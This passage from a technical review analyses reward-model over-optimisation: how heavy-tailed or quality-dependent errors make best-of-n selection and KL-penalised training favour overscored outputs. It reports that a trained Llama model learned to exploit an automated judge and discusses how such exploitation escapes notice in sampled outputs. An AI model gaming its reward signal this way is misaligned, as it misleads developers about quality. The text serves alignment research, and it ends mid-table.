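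Even when the error has a much heavier tail than the quality, its effect may appear only under very strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case in which the tail exponent is 6 for quality and 2.5 for error, but the errors are only 1/256 as large as the variation in quality. Score and quality become negatively correlated only when selection keeps about one output in four million or fewer.

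*Catastrophic Goodhart* simulated best-of-n selection for n up to 65,536. In five of the six combinations of quality and error distributions where the error was log-normal or Student-t, true quality rose and then began to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, which combined Student-t error (5 degrees of freedom) with Student-t quality (10 degrees of freedom), true quality peaked near the largest n. The positions of these peaks are approximate because the simulation ran only 100 trials at each n.

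The combination of log-normal errors and Student-t quality does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. A log-normal tail eventually shrinks faster than any power law, so Student-t quality has the heavier tail in the limit, and selection must eventually favour exceptional outputs again. That recovery would require an n far larger than anyone could draw, so for practical purposes the fall in quality is real.

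## Training with a KL penalty when the error is heavy-tailed

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so an enormous error affects the choice no more than an error just large enough to put a response first. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores. Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from wrong scores, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while the penalty stays close to zero.

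### The objective and its solution

Averaged over outputs, the penalised objective from the first section is

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π₀),

with π for the trained model, π₀ for the original and β for the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model moves but does not correct the score. Some recent training runs for reasoning models leave it out. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to exploit an automated judge at every β from 0.001 to 0.1, and to a similar degree as measured by a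 stronger judge. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. Neither experiment shows whether heavy tails were the cause.

The objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the average of e^(U/β) over the original model's outputs, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. This requires Z to be finite (Dymetman, 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*), which is guaranteed if the scores have an upper limit.

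If true quality and error are independent, the weight e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. The optimal model's average quality is therefore

E[V e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)],

which is what a perfect reward model would have achieved at the same β. The errors change the score and the KL divergence, but not the quality, as long as a solution exists. If quality and error are both Gaussian with mean zero, average quality is Var V/β and the overstatement is Var X/β. Their ratio is the same as under best-of-n, and weakening the penalty raises both.

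### Extreme scores at almost no KL cost

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty does not limit the average score when the scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like (Theorem 1).

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Values above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

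(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)].

For a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

Take a Pareto error with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1. It exceeds 10,000 with probability 10⁻¹², and the errors that do so average 15,000. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 15 to the mean error. The KL cost is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 = 0.020 nats,

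about a tenth of the divergence of best-of-2. A higher threshold makes the same increase cheaper.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Increase in average error | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

Raising the mean error requires a much larger KL divergence when the error is light-tailed. Dymetman proves that the way to reach a given mean with the smallest KL divergence is to weight each value x by e^(λx) for some λ. With a standard normal error, this shifts the whole distribution up by λ and requires λ²/2 nats, so an increase of 15 requires 112.5 nats. With an exponential error of the same standard deviation, the same increase requires 12.2 nats.

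A larger β doesn't solve the problem. Suppose β is 1,000,000. If the model produces Pareto errors above 10¹⁰ with probability 10⁻⁸, its average score rises by 150 points and the penalty subtracts only half a point. The objective has no maximum for any β, which is consistent with Dymetman's condition because Z is infinite.

Theorem 3 extends this result to language models. A language model appends one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can reach each complete sequence of tokens in only one way. Suitable next-token probabilities can therefore produce any distribution over complete sequences, including the one from the proof.

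Theorem 2 shows that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the original model's level as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, the new model differs from the original on only about one output in 1,000. If quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most about 0.001, whatever the relationship between quality and error. So the average score can grow without limit while average quality stays at the original model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Unlike the threshold results in the previous section, these three theorems don't require error and quality to be independent.

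The name comes from *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), which treats selection by threshold. One reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a second task loses all its ability at the first, and that it would still be a bad outcome for a developer if an alignment method left a model no better aligned than before.

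Such a model would also be hard to recognise from its outputs. The average overstatement is about 15 points, but 999 outputs in 1,000 have ordinary errors, so someone who reads 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. A developer who monitors the scores during training is more likely to notice the problem, because a score above 10,000 would stand out.

### How light the tail has to be

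According to Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, the optimal model's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit and the score is continuous. This is correct for Gaussian errors, as the formula Var V/β confirms. But the theorem's definition of a light tail also includes exponential and Laplace tails, for which the result fails.

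The proof uses the weights e^(U/β) at every β without checking that Z is finite. A Laplace error of scale b has a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b). When β is at or below b, the factor e^(x/β) grows at least as fast as the density shrinks, so Z is infinite and there is no optimal model. When β is above b, the weight on quality is e^(V/β), and 1/β stays below 1/b, the same limit that produced the plateau under best-of-n.

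The table below assumes standard normal quality and compares Laplace errors of scale 1 with Gaussian errors of the same variance.

| β | Average quality | Overstatement, Gaussian error | Overstatement, Laplace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 10.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 (Gaussian error only) | 4.00 | no optimal model |

With Laplace errors, quality approaches 1 as β falls towards 1, while the overstatement grows without limit. Reaching a quality of 0.99 takes a KL divergence of 96 nats, compared with 1.5 nats under Gaussian errors. Nearly all of the extra divergence comes from selecting for larger errors.

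Theorem 4 therefore needs tails thinner than every exponential, so that the averages of e^(λX) and e^(λV) are finite for every λ. Its conclusion is then correct, because the formula for average quality holds at every β and gives increasing weight to the best outputs as β falls. The earlier work stated this condition more carefully. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the proof appendix to the 2023 post, requires an error tail thinner than every exponential, and Thomas and Kwa put the boundary for tails of the form e^(−x^c) at c = 1, which is where Laplace errors fall.

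### Whether training would find such a model

Theorems 1 and 3 show that there are models with extreme scores and almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues stress that training won't necessarily find them. They think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the outputs it samples, and in the Pareto example errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs, so training is unlikely to find them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives the median of the largest of K draws as roughly (K/log 2)^(1/a), where a is the tail exponent. For ten million draws and a = 3, the median is 243. But a model whose errors exceed 243 with probability 0.04 gets the same 15-point increase with a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats, still less than a two-hundredth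 of what the Gaussian case requires. The theorem's limit depends on the far tail, but much less extreme errors are enough to make the penalty weak.

The other limit is that catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense cannot occur when scores are bounded. A language model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so its scores are always bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

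How much a bound on the error helps depends on how low it is. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, and Kwa and colleagues expect quality to stay close to the original level in that case. We can check this for independent errors. Suppose quality is standard normal, the developer allows 10 nats of KL divergence, and the errors follow the same Pareto distribution but with a bound of 10,000. In the model with the highest average score, about 37% of outputs have errors close to the bound, and average quality rises by only 0.003 standard deviations. If the bound is 10, average quality rises by 2.2, because pushing errors close to the bound uses only part of the KL budget and the rest goes into quality. With standard normal errors and no bound, the increase is 3.2.

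Clipping the scores at a low value is therefore a safeguard when the extreme scores are mostly errors. But when true quality is itself heavy-tailed, clipping also discards real differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developer clipped them.

### Best-of-n and stricter penalties

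Best-of-n cannot reproduce the low-KL model, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as before. The model in the Pareto example made errors above 10,000 a billion times as likely. Matching that with best-of-n would take a billion draws, which gives a KL divergence of 19.7 nats. Best-of-n can add 15 points to the average error with about 1,800 draws, but its KL divergence is then 6.5 nats instead of 0.02.

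Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a general limit on how much best-of-n can raise the score. They assume that

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−(t/K)^θ)

for some constants K and θ. Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The gain in score is then at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n, the score can grow no faster than a fixed power of the divergence.

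These bounds cover only the milder heavy tails. They cover errors whose tail shrinks as e^(−√t), with θ = 1/2. They do not cover Pareto, Student-t or log-normal errors for any θ, because those tails are eventually heavier than every tail of this form. For a Pareto error, the largest of n draws grows as n^(1/a), which is exponential in the KL divergence.

The bounds also limit how far the score can inflate, not how much quality can be lost. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under these tails is therefore only about score inflation. By the earlier result for bounded quality, best-of-n still falls back to the quality of an unselected output when the errors are independent and have a tail like e^(−√t).

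Even this protection depends on the selector always returning the largest of the n values. In one of their examples, it does so with a probability proportional to 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. If that probability were exactly 1/log n, the KL divergence would stay below 1 nat for every n, but with a tail of e^(−√t), the average error would still grow roughly as log n.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare output much more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new model's outputs. In the Pareto example, one output in 1,000 comes from the region that the model made a billion times as likely, so the average ratio is about a million and the divergence is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence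 limits the gain in score for the same family of tails. At order 2, the cap also limits the gain for any score with a finite standard deviation σ, including the one in the Pareto example, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gain by σ√(e^D − 1) when the cap is D nats. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post pointed out a drawback, which is that the original model has to be capable already if the new model cannot make any outcome vastly more likely.

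Zhang and colleagues also tested the two penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a small proxy reward model for training and a stronger one as the gold standard. They created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from the original, whereas under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off.

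Raising the scores to a power preserves their ranking, so best-of-n would have returned the same outputs every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training with a KL penalty is sensitive to the size of the scores, unlike best-of-n. It is weaker evidence about the effect of heavy tails, because raising the scores to the power 8 turns a score of 2 into 256 while β stays at 1, which also makes the penalty much weaker relative to large scores. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the Rényi penalty's advantage may come from being stronger at the same β.

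## Errors that are larger on worse or unfamiliar outputs

Most of the earlier results about tails assumed that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality. Without that assumption, even Gaussian errors can make the chosen output worse than a random one. In the earlier example where 1% of the errors were ten times as wide as the rest, the wide errors fell on good and bad outputs alike, and best-of-1,000 returned a good output about 55% of the time. That rate drops to about 3% if the wide errors fall only on bad outputs, and rises to more than 99% if they fall only on good ones. The overall distribution of errors is the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell from its tail which result to expect.

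### Quality moves towards the level with the widest errors

Suppose the errors are Gaussian with mean zero at every level of true quality v, but their standard deviation σ(v) depends on v. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality is bounded and σ(v) is continuous and largest at a single quality level, the average quality of outputs with a given score approaches that level as the score rises. The average quality of the best-of-n output also approaches that level as n grows.

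To see why, take the logarithm of the probability density of a score u for outputs of quality v. Apart from a constant, it is

−(u − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

Expanding the square gives a term −u²/(2σ(v)²), which outweighs all the others when u is large and is least negative where σ(v) is largest. If σ is the same for all outputs, so is this term. The next largest term, uv/σ², then favours the best outputs, which is why independent Gaussian errors lead to the highest available quality.

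For example, suppose good outputs have a true quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while bad outputs have a true quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. To score 4, a good output needs an error of 3, which is six standard deviations, while a bad output needs an error of 4, which is only four. If the two kinds are equally common, an output that scores 4 is about 11,000 times as likely to be bad as good. If both kinds had a standard deviation of 1, it would be 33 times as likely to be good as bad.

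Selection eventually favours outputs at the quality level where the reward model's errors are widest, which can be anywhere from the worst to the best. Gui and colleagues give the example of errors proportional to quality, U = V(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian with mean zero. If quality runs from −2 to 1, the errors are widest at −2, and best-of-n approaches the lowest quality available. Errors linked to quality can therefore do more harm than independent heavy-tailed errors, which at worst return quality to the unselected average.

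Gui and colleagues also simulated this case, with quality spread evenly over about 3.5 standard deviations and an error width that changed about sevenfold across that range. When errors were wider for better outputs, true quality was highest at n = 512, the largest n tested, for all six correlations between score and quality. When errors were wider for worse outputs, quality clearly fell for four of the six. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations, which left the chosen output worse than a random one. One of the reward models whose selections got worse still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

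If incorrect answers have heavier-tailed scores than correct ones, the chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer approaches zero as n grows, even if correct answers score higher on average.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete through their highest scores

Yano and colleagues reach the same conclusion for right-or-wrong answers by a different argument, which also gives an estimate of when the harm begins. Best-of-n returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Suppose the scores are Gaussian within each group, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones.

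The means determine what happens first. A second draw helps or harms only if one of the two answers is correct and the other is not. Going from one draw to two therefore changes accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2P − 1),

where P is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With Gaussian scores, P is above one half exactly when μ_c is greater than μ_w.

For large n, the highest correct score is roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n), and the highest incorrect score is roughly μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). The fraction p has little effect, because multiplying n by p only adds a constant to log n. The means stay fixed while √(2 log n) keeps growing, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the highest score.

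| | Correct answers vary more | Incorrect answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

Over-optimisation is the top right case. Setting the two highest scores equal gives √(2 log n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), so the turning point is

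n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n* is e^12.5, or about 270,000. A small difference in how precisely the reward model scores the two groups can therefore determine whether the harm starts almost immediately or only at an n too large to be used in practice.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one. This differs from the point where accuracy peaks, sometimes by a lot. The table below gives the accuracy of best-of-n when half of the answers are correct. Incorrect answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correct answers have a mean score of 1.

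| n | Accuracy if σ_c = 0.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Accuracy if σ_c = 0.8 (n* ≈ 270,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 71% | 79% |
| 100 | 43% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 81% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | 76% |
| 270,000 | under 1% | 65% |

When σ_c is 0.5, accuracy peaks at n = 5, close to n*, and drops below that of a random pick after about 60 draws. When σ_c is 0.8, accuracy peaks near n = 90, about 1/3,000 of n*, but does not drop back to 50% until about 5 million draws.

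Accuracy peaks early because it starts to fall as soon as a new winner is, on average, less likely to be correct than the one it replaces. This can happen long before the top incorrect score usually exceeds the top correct one. With σ_c = 0.5, the chance that an answer is correct peaks at 80% at a score of 1.33 and falls to 6% at a score of 3. About 17% of answers score above 1.33, so by the earlier result on ranks the best n is around 5. Accuracy returns to 50% at a larger n than n* because √(2 log n) overestimates the largest of n Gaussian draws.

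Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best n in their simulations. The σ_c = 0.8 column shows that this agreement can fail badly when n* is large. The formula correctly identifies the conditions that lead to a fall, but a developer who drew n* samples could go far past the peak.

When σ_c is 0.5, best-of-1,000 picks a correct answer 9% of the time, even though all the scores are Gaussian. In the earlier example, where errors were independent and Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, it did so 58% of the time. If the scores of correct answers vary more than those of incorrect ones, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, but the chance of a wrong choice shrinks roughly as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it would with a perfect judge.

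### Unbiased, light-tailed errors can still defeat selection

A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows by counterexample that the assumption of independence cannot be replaced with a weaker one, such as errors that average zero at every level of quality. In the example, true quality is standard normal. The reward model scores an output exactly if its quality is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds a Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Its errors are therefore unbiased and light-tailed at every level of quality, and it makes none on the best outputs.

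Selection still mostly misses the best outputs. Only about one output in a billion has a true quality above 6, so an output that scores above 6 is far more likely to be an ordinary one with an error of around three standard deviations. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4, the top 1.8%, average only 0.32. A perfect judge's top 1.8% would average 2.45.

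A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the limit of average quality as 0, the unselected average, but the limit is 1. Between −1 and 1 the error has the same distribution at every quality, so a very high score still favours the upper end of that range. Average quality approaches 1 slowly and is only 0.41 among outputs that score above 6. The footnote's main point still holds. With independent Gaussian errors, average quality would grow without limit as the score threshold rose, whereas here its limit is 1.

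Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, and by their theorem, independent light-tailed errors should not cause over-optimisation. They infer that error and quality were dependent, perhaps because outputs with large errors have features that raise the reward model's score but that people do not like.

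This argument works by elimination, and some alternatives remain. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the models they tested, or that a stronger search might have found heavy tails in their own models. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussian errors, like the earlier one, could also explain the result, since that mixture caused a long-lasting fall even though its errors were light-tailed and independent of quality.

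### How sparse data produces large errors

A reward model has to extrapolate to outputs unlike those in its training comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' extremal explanation is that its errors are worse there. Because these outputs are rare, average accuracy may hardly reflect the errors. Bastani and colleagues give two examples in which the average error is small but an optimiser can still find such outputs.

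The first is the treatment model mentioned earlier, which fails because it is too simple. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data on patients who received random doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's root-mean-square error is only 5.8 points, because it is badly wrong only for the top 1% of doses. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst recommends the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. This example has no random noise, and a new set of patients would produce the same line.

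The second example uses a model that could represent the truth. An agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and the rest to city A. The refugees' job prospects depend on a characteristic x, and the city makes no difference. The model includes an effect of x shared by both cities and an additional effect in city B. Since nearly all the data come from B, the analyst can estimate the sum of the two effects but has little evidence for how to divide it between them. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients to keep estimates stable, splits the sum equally.

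The model's predictions for city B are then correct, but its predictions for city A include only half the true effect of x. It therefore overestimates outcomes in A for people with a low x and underestimates them for people with a high x. These errors cancel out across all refugees, but the optimiser assigns only people with a low x to A, so any errors in the predictions for its chosen assignments are overestimates. If an increase of one standard deviation in x improves the outcome by b, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b per person from choosing cities this way, but the true gain is zero.

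In the larger refugee simulation described earlier, Bastani and colleagues found false gains with all three types of model they tried. They then evaluated the chosen assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data, a common check for unstable estimates. This removed most of the false gain for one type of random forest, but none of it for a penalised regression, whose retrained versions repeated the same errors.

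They argue that the risk is greatest with a medium amount of data. With little data, a model's predictions are visibly unstable, so people distrust them. With a lot, an analyst can check the chosen options directly against real outcomes. A medium amount is enough for a model to look accurate and stable on average, but too little to check the rare options that an optimiser tends to select. Reward models are often in a similar position, because ordinary comparisons rarely include outputs like the best of 10,000 samples.

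An output can be unfamiliar without being far from what the original language model writes. Best-of-n returns only outputs that the original model produced, but at large n it favours ones with rare features. Wahi points out that the reward model's errors may grow as the language model moves further from the original, but that distance alone does not determine the harm. The language model may move in a direction where the scores remain accurate, and a small change may make an existing flaw common. KL divergence from the original model is therefore an unreliable guide to the size of the reward model's errors.

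### Whether this is still the optimizer's curse

Bastani and colleagues call the false gains in both of their examples the "winner's curse", a term many researchers use interchangeably with "optimizer's curse". They acknowledge that earlier work, including Smith and Winkler's, dealt with a narrower problem, in which the model is correctly specified and errors come only from random noise in the data.

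There is a good case for keeping the narrower meaning of "optimizer's curse", because Smith and Winkler's theorem requires unbiased estimates, and the estimate for the maximum drug dose is too high however often the analyst repeats the study. The remedies also differ. A second, independent estimate corrects for noise, but not for systematic errors that both models share. To correct those, the analyst needs a better model, or data on the kinds of option that the optimiser chooses. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart.

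The argument for the broader meaning is that the optimiser favours options whose estimates are too high, whether by chance or because of a systematic flaw, and the decision-maker is disappointed either way. The narrower meaning may also lead people to think they have solved the problem once they have dealt with noise. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and reported its benefits. In 53, the reported benefits relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy.

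Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on what one treats as random. In the ridge regression example, a Bayesian might start with a prior under which the general effect of x and its extra effect in city B are equally likely to be large. This analyst would also split the sum equally, and the forecasts would be right on average over all the situations the prior allows, but wrong when the city makes no difference. The same question arises for a trained reward model, because its error is fixed for each output but varies between outputs, and best-of-n selects on that variation just as it would on random noise.

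The Gaussian examples in this section belong to the optimizer's curse even in the narrower sense. In the table of accuracies, correct answers have a true quality and an average score of 1, and incorrect answers have 0 for both. The scores are conditionally unbiased, as Smith and Winkler's theorem requires, and the theorem correctly predicts that the winning score will be too high. It does not predict the fall in accuracy to 9%, which happens because the incorrect answers have wider errors. Selection can therefore lower true quality even when the reward model's scores are unbiased.

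The narrower meaning is more useful for working out how much of over-optimisation the curse explains. If the term covers every error an optimiser selects for, the curse explains nearly all of the overstatement by definition, and the term no longer helps a developer decide whether to correct the scores or collect different training data.

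## What the errors of real reward models look like

In theory, the harm from selection depends on how heavy-tailed a reward model's errors are and on which outputs have the widest errors. Both are hard to measure. Anyone can score thousands of texts with an open reward model, but calculating the errors also requires the true quality of each text, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate.

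### What scores reveal about errors

If true quality has upper and lower limits, an output's score and its error can differ only by a bounded amount, so a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error. If quality has no limits, this implication can fail. For example, a reward model may give disastrous medical advice an ordinary score, which is an enormous error that the distribution of scores does not reveal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that scores can be light-tailed when quality and error are both heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues expect this to be unusual.

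A light-tailed error can also do harm if it varies more on bad outputs. We can test for this on problems with right and wrong answers. All incorrect answers to a problem have the same true quality, as do all correct ones, so any spread in scores within either group comes from the error. Comparing the two spreads shows whether the error's spread depends on quality.

### Two ways to examine a tail

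A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution, such as the Gaussian. The analyst sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at the same rank in a sample from the reference distribution. The points lie close to a straight line if the scores follow that distribution, and the highest points rise above the line if the scores have a heavier upper tail.

With 30,000 draws and a standard deviation of 1, the largest value averages about 4.1 for a Gaussian distribution and 47 for a Pareto distribution with a = 3, so the two are easy to tell apart on a plot. Light and heavy tails are harder to distinguish in intermediate cases. The largest value averages 7.2 for a Laplace distribution, which is light-tailed, but only 6.3 for a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed.

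The Hill estimator measures how quickly a tail shrinks. With the scores in descending order, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, the analyst chooses a number k of top scores and calculates

(1/k) × [log(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + log(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + log(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)].

For a power-law tail 1/t^a, this estimates 1/a, with a standard error of about 1/(a√k). For a light tail, the estimate drifts towards zero as the analyst looks at higher scores. A small k leaves few data points, while a large k includes scores outside the tail, so analysts calculate the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level.

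A single estimate can mislead. In a large sample from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the top 1% of values give an estimate of 0.18, which would wrongly suggest a power law with an exponent of about 5.5. The top 0.1% give 0.13. Adding 10 to every value reduces the first estimate to 0.06. This is a problem for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. A quantile plot avoids this problem because shifting the scores does not change whether the points fall on a straight line.

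Neither method can detect what is missing from the sample. If one output in 100,000 gets an enormous score, a sample of 30,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

### Early measurements of two open reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied both methods to a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project and to the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that a Llama 2 chat model wrote, starting from five random tokens.

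The OpenAssistant model's scores looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores for the Llama texts did too, with some left skew, and the Hill estimates never stabilised. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, with one outlier at the top, and the Hill estimate was around 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A power law with an exponent of 5 would give that value, but a light-tailed distribution can give a similar one, as the exponential example shows. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a language model rarely generates random tokens.

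They also searched for high-scoring sequences directly, by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, and the probability that Llama would write it was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. In the earlier Pareto example, 0.02 nats were enough to raise the average error by 15 points.

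The search therefore found none of the extreme scores, reachable with little KL divergence, that make a KL penalty fail. But it looked for high scores, not for texts that Llama was likely to write, and it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. None of these tests measured true quality, so they are only indirect evidence about errors.

### The shape of the scores for right and wrong answers

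Yano and colleagues also examined the shape of the score distribution in their large experiment, in which six newer reward models scored 10,000 answers to each problem. The problems covered mathematics, formal proof and programming.

They fitted nine families of distributions to the scores of answers that the language model Pythia-12B gave to one set of mathematics problems, and checked each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. The table shows how often five of the families passed the test for incorrect answers scored by four Skywork reward models.

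| Reward model | Normal | Student-t | Skew-normal | Laplace | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 45% | 48% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% | 0% | 8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 20% | 21% | 55% | 1% | 20% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 9% | 9% | 41% | 2% | 16% |

The main departure from the normal shape in these data is skew. The Student-t family, which can be nearly normal or have much heavier tails, passed hardly more often than the normal distribution. It should have passed far more often if heavy tails were the main departure. The skew-normal, a bell curve stretched to one side, has light tails and passed much more often. A skewed Student-t, which allows for both asymmetry and heavy tails, passed slightly less often than the skew-normal.

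This evidence has two weaknesses. Even the skew-normal failed on between 33% and 59% of the problems, whereas the correct family would pass on nearly all of them. The reported fit statistics also imply that each fit used only about 300 incorrect answers, so the test could not check the shape of the tail beyond roughly the top 1 in 300. Gui and colleagues recommend checking the tail more directly by plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. The slope at the highest scores estimates λ, which determines whether selection eventually succeeds. They did not use this check in their largest test of real reward models, which had only 32 answers per prompt.

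Yano and colleagues report statistics for 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers. The scores of incorrect answers were skewed left in 12 and right in six. On grade-school mathematics, these scores were skewed left for all six reward models, so the models' largest errors on wrong answers were mostly underestimates, which do little harm under best-of-n.

### Wrong answers usually have the wider scores

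Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones in all 18 combinations. The scores of incorrect answers had the larger variance in all but two, both of which paired Skywork-Qwen-4B with competition mathematics.

Yano and colleagues also compared the two groups problem by problem. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but incorrect ones varied more. If scores are Gaussian, accuracy then rises before it falls. In about another 10%, incorrect answers had both the higher average and the wider spread. Errors in these data therefore depend on answer quality, usually in the harmful direction.

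How soon this causes harm depends on how much the spreads differ. When the reward model RAMO scored answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the variances were 0.49 for correct answers and 1.4 for incorrect ones, and the averages differed by 1.2 points. With these values, the Gaussian formula gives an n* of about 20, where n* is the number of draws at which the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one. When Skywork-Qwen-8B scored Pythia's answers, the variances were 19 and 20, and n* is far more draws than anyone could make.

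In practice, accuracy fell much less often than the 71% figure might suggest. Averaged over all problems, it rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models with published figures. The gain was largest with Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 33.5% to 39.5%, and smallest with a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 31.5% to 34.3%. One likely reason is that many of the predicted turning points lie beyond 8,192 draws. Another is left skew, which widens the spread of incorrect scores without raising the highest ones. Comparing variances alone therefore overstates the risk that accuracy will fall.

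### Where selection failed

Gui and colleagues took the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 and compared how often they were correct with the average for the prompt. They did this for each of their 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In 59 combinations, the top four were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all on the programming test MBPP+.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth compared with average (points) | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
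|---|---|---|---|
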